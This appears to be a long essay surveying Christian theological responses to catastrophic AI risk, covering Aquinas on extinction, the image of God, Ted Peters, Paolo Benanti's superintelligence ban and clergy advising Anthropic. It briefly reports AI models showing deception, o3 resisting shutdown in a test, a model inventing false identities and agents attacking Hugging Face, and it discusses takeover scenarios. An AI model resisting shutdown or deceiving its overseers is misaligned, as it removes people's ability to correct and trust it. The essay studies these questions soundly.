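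Riedener's paper, which became the book chapter *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* in 2022, examines what would be wrong, by Aquinas's standards, if humanity drove itself extinct. The argument doesn't depend on how many people there might be.

Part of the answer is that humanity would fail in its purpose. Aquinas thought that creatures' natural inclinations show God's plan for them, and that people are naturally inclined to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it died out through its own actions, it would permanently breach that duty and lose every other way of flourishing in this life.

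If people died out because they could not control something they had built, they would also be guilty of pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest of sins. They would have overrated their own powers and made a decision about life and death for the whole species, when in his view such decisions belong to God.

Lastly, extinction would remove the most valuable thing in the universe. Aquinas taught that humans are the only bodily creatures able to know God, and that this is why they bear his image. Riedener compares a world of flourishing societies with a world containing one lizard basking in the sun, and says the difference is one of kind for Aquinas but only of degree for a standard utilitarian.

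Riedener classes the duty to avoid extinction with the duty not to kill, not with charity. Christians may favour those close to them when they give, but they may not kill a stranger, whether the victim dies next month or in a thousand years. Meaning no harm is no excuse either, because Aquinas requires due care. A driver who speeds over a crossing to get to a meeting on time does wrong even without intending to hurt anyone. Riedener therefore thinks Christians should work to reduce the risk even if that leaves them with considerably less for ordinary charity.

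That conclusion is much better supported for AI developers than for anyone else, since a duty not to cause harm binds the people who would cause it. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent, and says he isn't asking what any individual must do. A nurse who has never worked on AI is not in the position of the driver in his example. If she gives money to AI safety, she does it out of charity, and Aquinas allows her to put the people close to her first.

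The argument also leaves out much of what AI researchers worry about. Riedener considers only cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence takes its place, which excludes a case where machines kill everyone and carry on without people. He leaves open whether the universe might even become more valuable with "a more perfect form of reason" in it. A Christian who believes that no machine can know God would say that machines could not make the universe more valuable in this way, and could then apply all of Riedener's reasons to an AI takeover.

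Most of these arguments still assume that extinction is possible. For a believer who is sure that it isn't, the charge of pride is the most likely to still apply. In the Gospels, the devil invites Jesus to throw himself off the temple and quotes a psalm promising that angels will catch him. Jesus refuses because people must not put God to the test. By the same reasoning, even if God has promised that humanity will survive, nobody may gamble with everyone's life.

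### An Adventist warning

William Jones (2025) accepts a central part of the secular argument for catastrophic AI risk in *God, Humanity and AI*, a commentary published that November on a Seventh-day Adventist Church website. The church takes part of its name from the expectation that Christ will return soon, so its members might seem especially likely to leave the future of AI to God. Jones writes that superhuman autonomous systems would be "by nature, uncontrollable". He cites evidence that advanced models already show warning signs such as deception and self-preservation, and he expects people to keep gradually handing over control even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

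Jones mentions extinction only in passing, when he complains that the heads of AI companies are accepting, on everyone else's behalf, a risk of killing everyone. He mainly predicts that humanity will be disempowered, which the doctrine of the Second Coming does not rule out. For him, belief in the last days makes the danger easier to believe. He warns that future systems may lead people astray less like the golden calf and more like "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy". A reader who already expects great deceivers before the end can easily imagine a machine among them. He proposes ordinary policy remedies, namely licensing, safety standards and legal liability for the companies.

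The article is weak evidence of what Adventists in general believe. The website labels it as commentary, and it first appeared in *Liberty* magazine. The Future of Life Institute's *William Jones* profiles the man who leads its work with religious groups. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies. The article mentions no affiliation, but it cites the institute's work, and this Jones is very probably the author. If so, the article shows that an Adventist outlet was willing to publish the warning, but not that Adventists had arrived at it themselves.

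The church's own scholars are more reassuring. In the Biblical Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Use in the Church* (2026), an ethics committee tells Adventists not to fear scenarios in which AI takes over the world, because God is guiding history. But it still insists that people should not give machines control over human beings.

The committee and Jones disagree more about how AI systems behave than about the end of the world. The committee believes that algorithms, programmers' inputs and training data determine and limit what an AI system produces, and it blames the harm on the sinful people who program and operate such systems. This view can hardly account for a system that acts against the wishes of everyone involved. The deception in the British AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests supports Jones on this point.

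## Theologians on the image of God and machines that outthink people

Theologians who write about AI usually start with the image of God. Genesis doesn't define this image, and theologians have interpreted it in three main ways. A machine that outthinks people would be most troubling for the view that the image lies in reason and least troubling for the view that it lies in relationships.

On the substantive reading, the image is a capacity that people have and animals lack, usually reason. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, Lumbreras (2022) traces this reading to Augustine, who found the image in the mind's memory, intellect and will, and to Aquinas, who found it in humanity's intellectual nature. On the functional reading, the image is a task. The biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton argues that Genesis gives people the royal office of representing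 God on earth and ruling on his behalf. On the relational reading, people resemble God because they can form relationships with him and with one another. Lumbreras credits this view to the twentieth-century Protestant theologians Karl Barth and Emil Brunner, and considers it the most widely supported today.

Marius Dorobantu, an Orthodox theologian at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, writes in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the substantive reading lost most of its supporters because of evolutionary science. Researchers found that other animals have, at least in part, most of the mental abilities people had thought uniquely human. Theologians responded by moving to the functional and relational readings, which Dorobantu thinks are better theology anyway. He expects AI to push them further in the same direction.

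Dorobantu's own interest began with the board game Go, which he has played for most of his life. He found it shattering when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Go masters often explain a move by saying that it felt good or looked beautiful. He wondered how different people and computers really were if a computer could beat them.

### The image as reason

Superintelligence would show that people are not the most rational beings, just as animals had shown that they are not the only ones with some reason. Dorobantu concludes that people may be more rational than other animals but are certainly not the apex of rationality.

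People could still bear the image of God if a machine outthought them. Aquinas taught that angels have greater intellects than people and are, in that respect, more perfectly in God's image, but he held that people bear it too. A believer who holds the substantive reading therefore already accepts that some creatures outthink humanity. Superintelligence would threaten a narrower claim, that people are the only creatures with bodies who bear the image, and only if the machine really reasoned.

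Many believers deny that it would. Pope Leo's encyclical, for example, treats AI as an imitation of some human skills. Lumbreras suggests locating the image of God in what she calls interiority, the inner experience of understanding, feeling and willing, rather than in reason. She compares a chatbot to a cockatoo that has learned by imitation to say "I missed you". The bird's words are not evidence that it has the feeling.

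She acknowledges a drawback to her suggestion. Animals have inner experience too, so they would bear the image to some degree, and a doctrine that allows degrees could be dangerous if anyone applied it to people. Her suggestion also has little bearing on safety because, as Christians for Impact argues, a machine could be dangerous without a soul.

### The image as rule

Dorobantu asks whether robots that ruled the world better than people would also be better images of God. He takes the prospect seriously, and is convinced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could contain a superintelligence because it would see through any plan to do so. But he thinks people are more likely to hand over power than to lose it in a rebellion. Algorithms already influence what people read, how much they can borrow and which medical treatment they choose, and people accept this because it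 is convenient. A machine could also improve on human stewardship without doing very well, given factory farming and global warming.

Dorobantu takes his answer from the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who taught that people have a priestly calling. In Stăniloae's view, God made the world so that people could raise it towards him through their free work, and so meet him in it. Some futurists have a similar-sounding hope that machines will fill the universe with intelligence. Dorobantu replies that information is not spirit, and that filling the universe with information would be pointless without God's love. He concludes that theologians should put more weight on the spiritual side of human stewardship and less on its historical side, where AI may do better.

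Dorobantu treats superintelligence mainly as a problem about what makes people distinctive. The functional reading seems to imply that losing control of AI would itself be a theological harm, though he does not say so. If God appointed people to govern the earth, people who can no longer correct or stop their machines cannot do what God made them to do. That would be true even if nobody died and the machines governed well. A secular researcher who judged outcomes only by human welfare might call the same situation a success.

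The implication doesn't rule out using AI. Psephizo's *What does the rise of artificial intelligence tell us about being human?* describes human rule as authority delegated by God, with a responsibility to manage and care for the world. A farm manager can hire help and still manage the farm, but if she signs it over to the help and can't get it back, she has given away something that was never hers. On this analogy, the harm begins when people can no longer take their authority back, which is close to the point at which Bengio and colleagues start to speak of loss of control. Lumbreras argues that AI trained to help people make moral decisions could make them better bearers of the image in the functional sense.

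Arnold (2026), in *Thinking AI, Theologically*, comes closer than Dorobantu to calling the surrender itself a harm. She writes that using AI as a substitute for human thought and creativity compromises the image of God. But she is concerned with people who stop thinking for themselves, and her argument would have to be extended to cover governments that cannot switch off a machine.

In an older objection to the functional reading, theologians of disability complain that if the image consists in ruling, people who cannot rule seem to bear it less fully. The natural reply is that the image lies in God's appointment, which people keep whether or not they can act on it. The same reply would apply if humanity lost power to machines. Like a deposed king who is still the rightful king, people would keep the image, and the wrong would lie in their being unable to live it out.

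Dorobantu's emphasis on priesthood makes the harm from machine government smaller. If people serve as stewards mainly by offering the world to God, they could go on doing so under machine rule, much as monks have prayed under dictatorships. Extinction would end this service, because nobody would be left to pray. So the more fully a theologian protects the doctrine of the image of God from superintelligence in this way, the less reason the doctrine gives to fear anything short of extinction.

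### The image as relationship

Dorobantu argues that a machine might match people at every task and still not form relationships as they do. People need one another because they can be hurt and will die, and a real relationship requires both sides to take that risk. Christians believe that God took it too, by becoming human and dying on a cross. A machine with backup copies would be practically immortal. Dorobantu also expects it to make every decision by cold calculation, so it would be unlikely to fall in love or look for God. He suggests that people may be able to resemble God in their relationships precisely because they are less intelligent than AI.

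The part about cold calculation already looks doubtful, because Mythos 5's unfounded conclusions that its targets were simulated were closer to rationalisation than to hyper-rationality. Dorobantu's earlier article, *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, used the things AI did badly as clues that relationships are what make people distinctive. That evidence is fragile because AI keeps getting better at things it used to do badly. In *The Relational Turn in Understanding Personhood*, Watts and Dorobantu acknowledge that AI researchers have largely neglected relational intelligence and that this may soon change.

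The relational reading would survive even if humans lost the final say over the earth. Unlike that authority, a relationship with God is open to any number of creatures, so a machine that had one would take nothing away from anyone else. Dorobantu thinks it unwise to declare that machines will never become selves, but he rules out the idea that greater intelligence by itself would make a creature more like God. A believer who agrees with him can accept any forecast of what AI will be able to do.

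But the relational reading gives believers less reason to fear a loss of control than the functional one does. Prisoners and slaves have loved God and their neighbours, so people ruled by machines presumably could too. The danger would come from a machine that cut people off from one another or killed them.

Dorobantu also does not discuss what his argument means for safety. He expects machines to have different senses, needs and motives from people, and calls this good news because it leaves human relationships distinctive. But a powerful system with alien motives is just what people worried about alignment fear. Human vulnerability also poses a risk, because a machine can try to exploit it without forming any real relationship.

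### Ted Peters and the pause letter

Ted Peters, a Lutheran pastor and emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, calls himself a public theologian, meaning one who offers the church's thinking to the wider world. In Patheos' *AI Warning* (2023), he said he had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation and called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause.

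Peters accepted the letter's call for action. He was impressed that people who built AI were afraid of it, and he hoped lawmakers would use the six months to write rules. But he doubted most of the letter's argument and did not share its main fear. In the same article he denied that AI is really intelligent, wrote that "what we fear is not intelligence but rather sin," and told readers to worry about hackers, propagandists, terrorists and the designers of killer robots.

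Even so, Peters warned that nobody would come to the rescue if AI got out of hand. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the master returns just in time to stop the magic his apprentice has let loose, but Peters wrote that people today have no master sorcerer. This is surprising from a pastor, and he did not discuss whether God might intervene.

He was much clearer about what he rejected in transhumanism, the movement to use technology to outgrow human limits. He summed up its vision as "extinction for us and utopia for our successors". A year earlier, Peters (2022), in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, had argued that intelligence has no built-in moral compass, so more of it would not bring anyone closer to God. That also gives him a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be kind. He is not hostile to transhumanists, however, and in the same article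 he advises theologians to board the transhumanist train and get off when it approaches danger. Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, asks whether Christians could use some of the movement's zeal for holy purposes.

Peters gave superintelligence more attention in 2024. *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence* (Peters, 2024) echoes the 2023 extinction statement and calls for regulation. In it, he imagines several superintelligences competing for control, like a chess game with many queens in which people are the pawns. He still doubts that such machines are coming, relying on the AI critic Erik Larson, who argues that nobody has a theory of how today's systems could become generally intelligent.

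Peters drew on the doctrine of sin to make a useful point about alignment. In *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, Molhoek and Peters (2024) note that many proposals aim to keep AI under human control, but argue that this is no protection if the human is malicious. A system that did exactly what a tyrant wanted would still be under human control. Secular researchers also worry about misuse, but a Christian who believes that everyone is sinful has a particular reason not to treat human control as sufficient.

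Peters is also the sole author of *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, the article in the journal *Religions* that opens with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Published on 28 July 2025, the article calls AGI and superintelligence "unlikely though not impossible" (Peters, 2025). This assessment depends heavily on his definition of intelligence. He lists seven marks of it, including problem-solving, self-reflection and judgement, and he thinks the essential thing is a self that sets its own goals. In a footnote he considers machines that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole, and comments that they would not necessarily be intelligent. Superintelligence could therefore be unlikely by his definition even if machines took over the world.

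I think the same emphasis on selfhood misleads him about misalignment. He suggests that a system which schemes in pursuit of its own aims may be showing moral intelligence, and he asks whether forcing it to obey people would be slavery. But the coin-collecting agent also had the wrong aim, yet it had made no moral judgement. Researchers can correct a system like that without settling whether it has dignity.

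Peters ends the article with a worry that few safety researchers would put first. If governments forbid the most advanced AI, people may never find out whether a machine could become a self, and he asks whether they can live with not knowing. He had in effect already answered in May of that year, when he co-signed an open letter to President Trump that opposed building autonomous machines smarter than people.

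By November 2025 he was naming two great dangers, extinction by superintelligence and bad actors using AI to dominate the world. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), he welcomed the new call to prohibit superintelligence. He also saw a possible first sign of a machine self in a test by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down. The test is weak evidence of a self, since staying switched on helps with almost any task, but it is better evidence for the problem he had played down in 2023, that a system may resist the people in charge of it.

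In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, written after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Peters described a tiger that had escaped from the zoo and asked whether it was time to raise the fences. He added that AI models' abilities were quickly outpacing the constraints on them. He still warns against looking to technology for salvation, but no longer tells readers that human malice is the only thing to fear.

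### Whether restating human uniqueness is enough

Andrew Proudfoot thinks theologians have responded badly to the possibility of conscious machines. In *How to Say Thou to a Conscious Machine* (2025), a prize essay in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, he contrasts them with secular society, which has explored the possibility in films and in debates about superintelligence and existential risk. He writes that theologians have generally been sceptical and have commonly reacted by defending human uniqueness with appeals to the image of God.

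He offers little evidence of how common it is, and the only work he cites for it is a 2011 article by Joshua Moritz about evolution. But the podcast host DZ Kalman shares this impression. In Sinai and Synapses' *The Image of God in the Age of AI*, Kalman says that almost any rabbi, priest or minister asked about AI will mention the image of God within five minutes. One exception is *Religious AI as an Option to the Risks of Superintelligence* (2021), an essay in the journal *Theology and Science* that proposes building religious AI to make extinction less likely.

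Proudfoot's main complaint is that theologians rely too heavily on one theory of the mind. Their scepticism often depends on the belief that consciousness belongs to a God-given soul. He argues that if consciousness turned out to emerge from sufficiently complex processing, Christianity would look as unprepared as some Christians were for evolution, and it would lose more of its influence. He also thinks theologians who dismiss this possibility have less to contribute to current decisions about AI.

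Proudfoot draws on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished between treating something as an object to use (an "It") and meeting it as another subject (a "Thou"). Buber thought a person could meet even a tree or a cat as a Thou, so the two sides need not be equals. Proudfoot argues that a person could also meet a conscious machine as a Thou, if it could understand that others exist for their own sake and not just for its purposes. In Buber's example of a teacher and a pupil, the teacher has to see things from the pupil's side as well as her own, and must not exploit the pupil. Proudfoot thinks people would have to bring up a conscious machine with similar care, and that if they failed they would create a sociopath. He links this to the problem of giving AI the right values.

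The proposal works less well for superintelligence than for the machines he has in mind. Buber's teacher knows more than the pupil, but a superintelligence would soon know more than its teachers, and people would then depend on its restraint. Proudfoot's argument also applies only to machines that are conscious, since nobody could bring up an unconscious one to feel empathy.

Proudfoot objects to restating human uniqueness, but a stronger objection than his is that doing so doesn't answer the risk argument. A theologian can say that only people bear God's image without addressing what machines will do.

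The best defence of the practice is that the risk argument also needs an account of why people matter. Peters gives one in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, a 2026 exchange with a philosopher and ethicist who favours developing AI even if it leads to a posthuman species. He borrows Bostrom's distinction between dignity as a kind of excellence, which some people have more of than others and which technology could increase, and the dignity every person has from birth, whatever their abilities. If dignity were only a kind of excellence, a superintelligence might have more of it than any human, and a superintelligence that replaced humanity might seem an improvement. Peters refuses to give up inborn dignity, though he accepts that the metaphysics behind it may be out of date.

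Sanz de la Fuente objects that putting humanity at the centre has helped cause the environmental crisis, and that people were dehumanising one another long before AI. She would give machines a lesser kind of dignity, so that programmers and users think about how they treat machines. Her historical points are fair, but they count against people who ignored human dignity more than against the belief that everyone has it. Respecting machines would also do little to protect people from them.

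Inborn dignity does not settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin*, part of the same series, one contributor agrees that dignity depends on value before God, not on superior intelligence, and on that basis imagines humans and posthumans living in harmony. Peters quotes Dorobantu as saying that Christians would have every reason to welcome machines with authentic selves as neighbours, which leaves open whether such neighbours would be safe.

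The defence is also much stronger when theologians don't predict what machines will be unable to do. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* argues that the basic mistake is to put people and AI on a single scale of intelligence. Technologists make this mistake when they predict that machines will supersede humanity, and some Christians make it when they try desperately to prove that AI cannot reason or create. A believer who measures human worth on that scale has to defend it again each time a better model comes out.

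## Paolo Benanti and other clergy who advise on advanced AI

Paolo Benanti defends human uniqueness as firmly as any of these theologians, but he also proposes that governments forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public has clearly consented.

Benanti is a friar of the Third Order Regular, a branch of the Franciscans. According to Roland Berger's *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, he studied engineering, dropped out, joined the order and earned a doctorate in moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, where he began teaching the ethics of technology in 2008. Zeale's *Pope Leo’s encyclical deserves serious attention from the scientific community* reports that he chairs the Italian government's commission on AI and information and used to sit on the UN Secretary-General's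 advisory body on AI.

Benanti plays down his influence in the Vatican. He told Roland Berger that he doesn't whisper in the pope's ear, and that consultants like him write documents when the Holy See has a specific question. His essay *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* is therefore evidence of one adviser's views, despite its title.

### An argument that works without the soul

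Benanti regards wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty as qualities of the soul, and he thinks that confusing data processing with wisdom is a grave spiritual error. He also warns that people may unintentionally set up a "lifeless authority" over themselves, either by building systems they cannot control or by handing over too many important decisions.

His proposals cover much more than superintelligence. He wants the law to treat AI systems as objects, never as persons with rights, so that developers, companies and governments remain responsible for what the systems do. He believes no machine should decide to kill, whether in war, in a court or in a hospital. He also asks for binding treaties, independent oversight and a right to live without AI.

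His demand about superintelligence needs only a few claims:

1. Companies are spending heavily to build systems that would surpass human abilities.
2. People might be unable to control such systems, or might hand over so many decisions that they stopped governing themselves.
3. It is morally unacceptable to build an uncontrollable system or to give up that much control.
4. Nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public has not agreed to the attempt.
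5. Governments should therefore not permit superintelligence until both of those things change.

Benanti doesn't state the fourth claim outright, but his demand would make little sense without it. None of the five claims is about the soul. The first two are ordinary claims about companies and machines, and an atheist who values self-government, or who just wants to stay alive, has reason enough to accept the third. The demand would be just as strong if machines turned out to have experiences or people turned out not to have souls.

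He also says little about why a machine might pursue aims its makers did not intend, which is where most safety researchers would begin. His argument depends only on the possibility that control fails, whatever the cause.

### The Rome appeal of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, at the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome, a group of mostly secular experts made almost the same demand without mentioning souls. Benanti was the group's scientific coordinator. Leo XIV (2025), in *Audience with participants in the “World Meeting on Human Fraternity”*, welcomed the participants and named the organisers, including St Peter's Basilica and the Fratelli Tutti Foundation.

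Ernesto Belisario, an Italian lawyer who helped write the appeal, described the process in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). The foundation launched the project after Leo's election, and the journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated it over about 100 days. The group first met online, then met in the Vatican on 11 September and went through the text line by line, arguing over adjectives, commas and the meaning of "superintelligence".

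Yoshua Bengio attended in person, along with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed the work online. The group also included people with different concerns, such as Abeba Birhane, who is best known for studying the harms of AI already in use, and Nnenna Nwakanma, who campaigns for open access to the internet.

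A copy of the text, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists 18 drafters, of whom Benanti is the only cleric. Belisario instead counts one of the 18, the musician will.i.am, as a supporter who joined after publication. The Nobel laureates Maria Ressa and Giorgio Parisi also added their names. The appeal shows that a Vatican foundation was willing to sponsor a warning about superintelligence, but it is poor evidence of what clergy in general believe. The drafters addressed it to the pope, who did not issue it himself.

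*Fraternity in the age of AI*, as the drafters called their text, contains eleven principles. Several of them bear on catastrophic risk:

- The law must prohibit uncontrollable systems and the excessive delegation of decisions to AI.
- Nobody should develop superintelligence before there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably", and clear public consent.
- AI must never make life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, health care or the courts.
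- Developers must submit their systems to independent testing before release and throughout their use.
- Companies and countries must avoid an irresponsible race towards ever more powerful AI.

The drafters also want a binding treaty and an independent institution with the power to enforce it. Belisario compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines it inspecting large AI laboratories.

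The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The drafters mention threats to human welfare and ask for designs that avoid catastrophic effects, but their examples of such effects are deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy. Signing meant agreeing that uncontrollable AI is a real enough prospect to outlaw, but not that it might kill everyone. This probably made it easier for people as different as Tegmark and Birhane to sign.

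The condition about scientific consensus amounts to an open-ended ban for as long as experts disagree widely about loss of control, as they do now. A developer could complain that this gives doubters a veto, but drug companies also have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The drafters don't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and a treaty would have to settle that. In Rome in July 2026, another group of experts made a more immediate request for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration*.

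### What the soul adds

Benanti's essay and the appeal overlap closely, sometimes almost word for word, which makes his additions easy to pick out. The appeal describes human intelligence as a capacity for wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty. Benanti uses the same description and attributes these qualities to the soul. He also writes that no algorithm can possess the breath of life, and that computation probably cannot produce subjective experience.

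These beliefs matter most if the technical problem is solved. Suppose scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and controllable, and voters approved it. That would meet Benanti's two conditions, and a researcher who had worried only about control would have no objection left. Benanti would still object to letting the system send someone to prison or choose whom to kill, because he thinks such an act loses its moral weight when a machine makes the decision. On this view, a human judge should pass sentence even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

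Secular thinkers can reach a similar conclusion. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that only someone who can answer for a killing should be allowed to decide on it. But a secular opponent would usually have to admit that some future machine might qualify as a moral agent. Benanti does not, because he believes no improvement in a machine's performance would give it a soul, so his reason for keeping certain decisions human is permanent. He also doesn't have to worry that switching off a machine might wrong it, though several readers of his essay objected to ruling out AI rights in advance.

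If machines came to make better decisions than doctors about who should receive scarce treatment, a permanent rule that humans make those decisions would lead to more deaths. Benanti doesn't discuss how many deaths would justify abandoning the rule.

One reader, otherwise sympathetic to the essay, objected that nobody knows what souls do. The reader worried that people who hear that machines lack a divine spark may conclude that AI can never be creative enough to pose certain dangers, and wanted a strong technical argument before anyone ruled those dangers out.

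Benanti's best reply is that he sets no such limit. He allows for AI that reaches the functional benchmarks of AGI, but argues that it might still have no subjective experience. Someone sure that machines could never surpass people would also have little reason to ask for a law against building ones that do. On this reading, his claims about the soul concern what happens inside a machine, not what it can do.

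The reply weakens another part of Benanti's case, though. If a machine could imitate wisdom perfectly, its lack of real wisdom would never show in its decisions, so he could not argue that this lack would make handing decisions over lead to bad ones. He would have only the argument about moral weight. If the lack would show, he is predicting that machines will always fail noticeably at moral judgement, and the reader's objection applies after all. He can avoid the dilemma by citing evidence that current systems behave badly, such as the British AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, but that evidence is unrelated to souls and might change with the next model.

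Benanti has publicly accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI, and he signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. His essay does not mention extinction. Some of his other statements from 2026 warn of a different danger, that AI will give a few people too much power. Zeale quotes his *Nature* article on how AI concentrates power. At a Vatican seminar that March, he called technology "a configuration of power and a form of order", according to a Vatican News report that Currier (2026) reproduces.

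### Clergy who talk to the companies

Bishop Paul Tighe is second-in-command of the Vatican's Dicastery (roughly, ministry) for Culture and Education and one of its main contacts with Silicon Valley. The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work* traces the contact to 2016, when technology executives including Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, asked a French priest how to reach the Vatican. Tighe remembers that they "wanted to alert us to something that was coming". The resulting meetings became the annual Minerva Dialogues, closed sessions in Rome between executives and Catholic officials.

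Tighe also travels often to California. On one visit, he spent a day in discussion with Anthropic and a second day with other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to Fr Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Los Altos. McGuire, who told journalists about the visit in May 2026, took part in the discussions, as did Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University (Crux, *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI*, 2026).

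Tighe's public warnings are mostly about AI's effects on society. *Vatican official warns of AI’s hidden costs to environment, work and society* (Mac Donald, 2025) reports that he spoke in Dublin in August 2025 about AI's harm to the environment, its effect on jobs and the dangers of "techno optimism". He told the Irish Times that AI can magnify people's worst tendencies as well as their best, and that better medical technology could widen inequality. He came closest to the argument for catastrophic risk in Christian Today's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say*, where he said that AI's creators are making "another type of entity" and not trying to re-create humans. He did not go on to warn about control, and none of these statements shows that he accepts the argument for catastrophic risk.

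McGuire comes closer. He studied cryptosystems in Dublin and ran a computer industry association before he became a priest. Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I.* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, contacted him and asked for the Vatican's help because the industry was moving so fast. McGuire then advised on the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave.

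The acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) confirm that McGuire, Tighe and Green gave detailed comments or took part in discussion. The list also includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers known for warning about AI takeover. Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking AI Thorstad set out to refute, wrote much of the section on safety. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to give very high priority to accepting correction from legitimate human overseers, and fixed rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. So the clergy commented on a text that treats loss of control as a serious danger, but commenting did not commit them to that view.

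McGuire told Observer that AI has no soul, but he thinks machines develop judgement in a similar way to people, through repetition, correction and exposure to human conduct. He calls this "the genuine formation of a conscience", and he fears that machines without it would simply reflect the good and evil in the world. This is a fear about alignment, but a narrower one than safety researchers have, because a model can also acquire an aim that nobody held, as the agent that ignored the coin did.

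McGuire and Benanti both deny that machines have souls. Benanti thinks moral reasoning belongs to the soul, so the safe course is to keep machines as tools. McGuire, however, thinks a machine can acquire something like a conscience, so it makes sense to try to give it a good one. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, both to accept correction and to care about doing right. It admits that these aims may conflict, and it is uncomfortable asking Claude to act in a way that Claude's own ethics might reject. Benanti would see no conflict, because a tool has no ethics to override. But his answer would not help an engineer whose system resisted correction because of values it had learned in training, whether or not those values counted as ethics.

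In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders to its headquarters for two days of discussion (Business Report, 2026). Green told reporters that the central question was what it means to give someone a moral formation (Aleteia, 2026). The group also discussed how Claude should respond to grieving people and whether an AI could be a "child of God". McGuire comments in The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* that the company is growing something without fully knowing what it will become. This is close to the premise about unintended aims, and he has also said he wants the industry to slow down and understand its models better. But he has not claimed, at least in these interviews, that such a system could escape control or cause human extinction.

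According to beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, some Anthropic staff at the meeting did not want to rule out that they owed a moral duty to what they were creating, while others found that idea unhelpful. Several senior staff became visibly emotional about how AI development had gone and where it might lead.

Other clergy have also talked with AI developers, but their public remarks have mostly been about topics other than catastrophic risk. Fr Philip Larrey, who teaches at Boston College, told Christian Today that he talks to AI developers about possible threats as well as possibilities, but the questions he described were whether AI resembles the angels and whether a soul can leave its body. Three American cardinals spent several days with the leaders of frontier AI laboratories in August 2026. Afterwards one of them, Robert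 McElroy of Washington, warned in a homily that millions of workers would lose their jobs within ten years, according to Hale (2026). Archbishop Eamon Martin discussed the pope's encyclical and the ethical governance of AI with OpenAI's Irish staff, as The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Martin urges ethical AI in talks with OpenAI Ireland* reported in July 2026.

These men's preoccupation with jobs does not show that they reject the warning about catastrophic risk, since much of what they say to developers is private. For example, *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) reports that San Francisco pastors, rabbis and ministers discussed AI in October 2026 at a university meeting that barred the press.

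### Whether the advice lends companies respectability

Critics suspect that clergy who advise AI companies make them look more responsible than they are. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, Green recalled that some of the Christians Anthropic invited in March initially wondered whether the company wanted political allies. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Green and other Catholic scholars filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Crux reports that the Vatican gave Anthropic the only company seat at the launch of the encyclical in May, and that some critics compared this to giving it an award.

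McGuire, drawing on his Irish background, replies that people wrongly treated anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy during the conflict in Northern Ireland. He says AI companies will build the future whether or not the church talks to them, and he believes they can still change course. He defends the choice of Anthropic by pointing to its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. By his estimate, the company employs about 60 of the world's 100 or so specialists in the field. Green found the company's staff sincere but thought they had blind spots.

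Sincerity doesn't answer the charge, because a sincere company benefits from a bishop's name as much as a cynical one. In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) conceded that every laboratory's incentives, including Anthropic's, can conflict with doing the right thing. McGuire's argument about influence is better. If clergy can make AI safer, that may be worth some undeserved good publicity. But outsiders have little way to check whether they have, because Anthropic names its commenters without explaining what it changed in response. The model that invented false identities in the British tests also came from Anthropic, six months after the company published the constitution. Advice about the model's character was evidently not enough to make it safe, at least with its misuse filters switched off.

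The charge is weakest against the Minerva Dialogues. According to Christian Today, their confidentiality rule protects participants who don't want to tie their companies to the Catholic brand. A company that conceals its attendance gains no respectability from it, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging what the meetings achieve.

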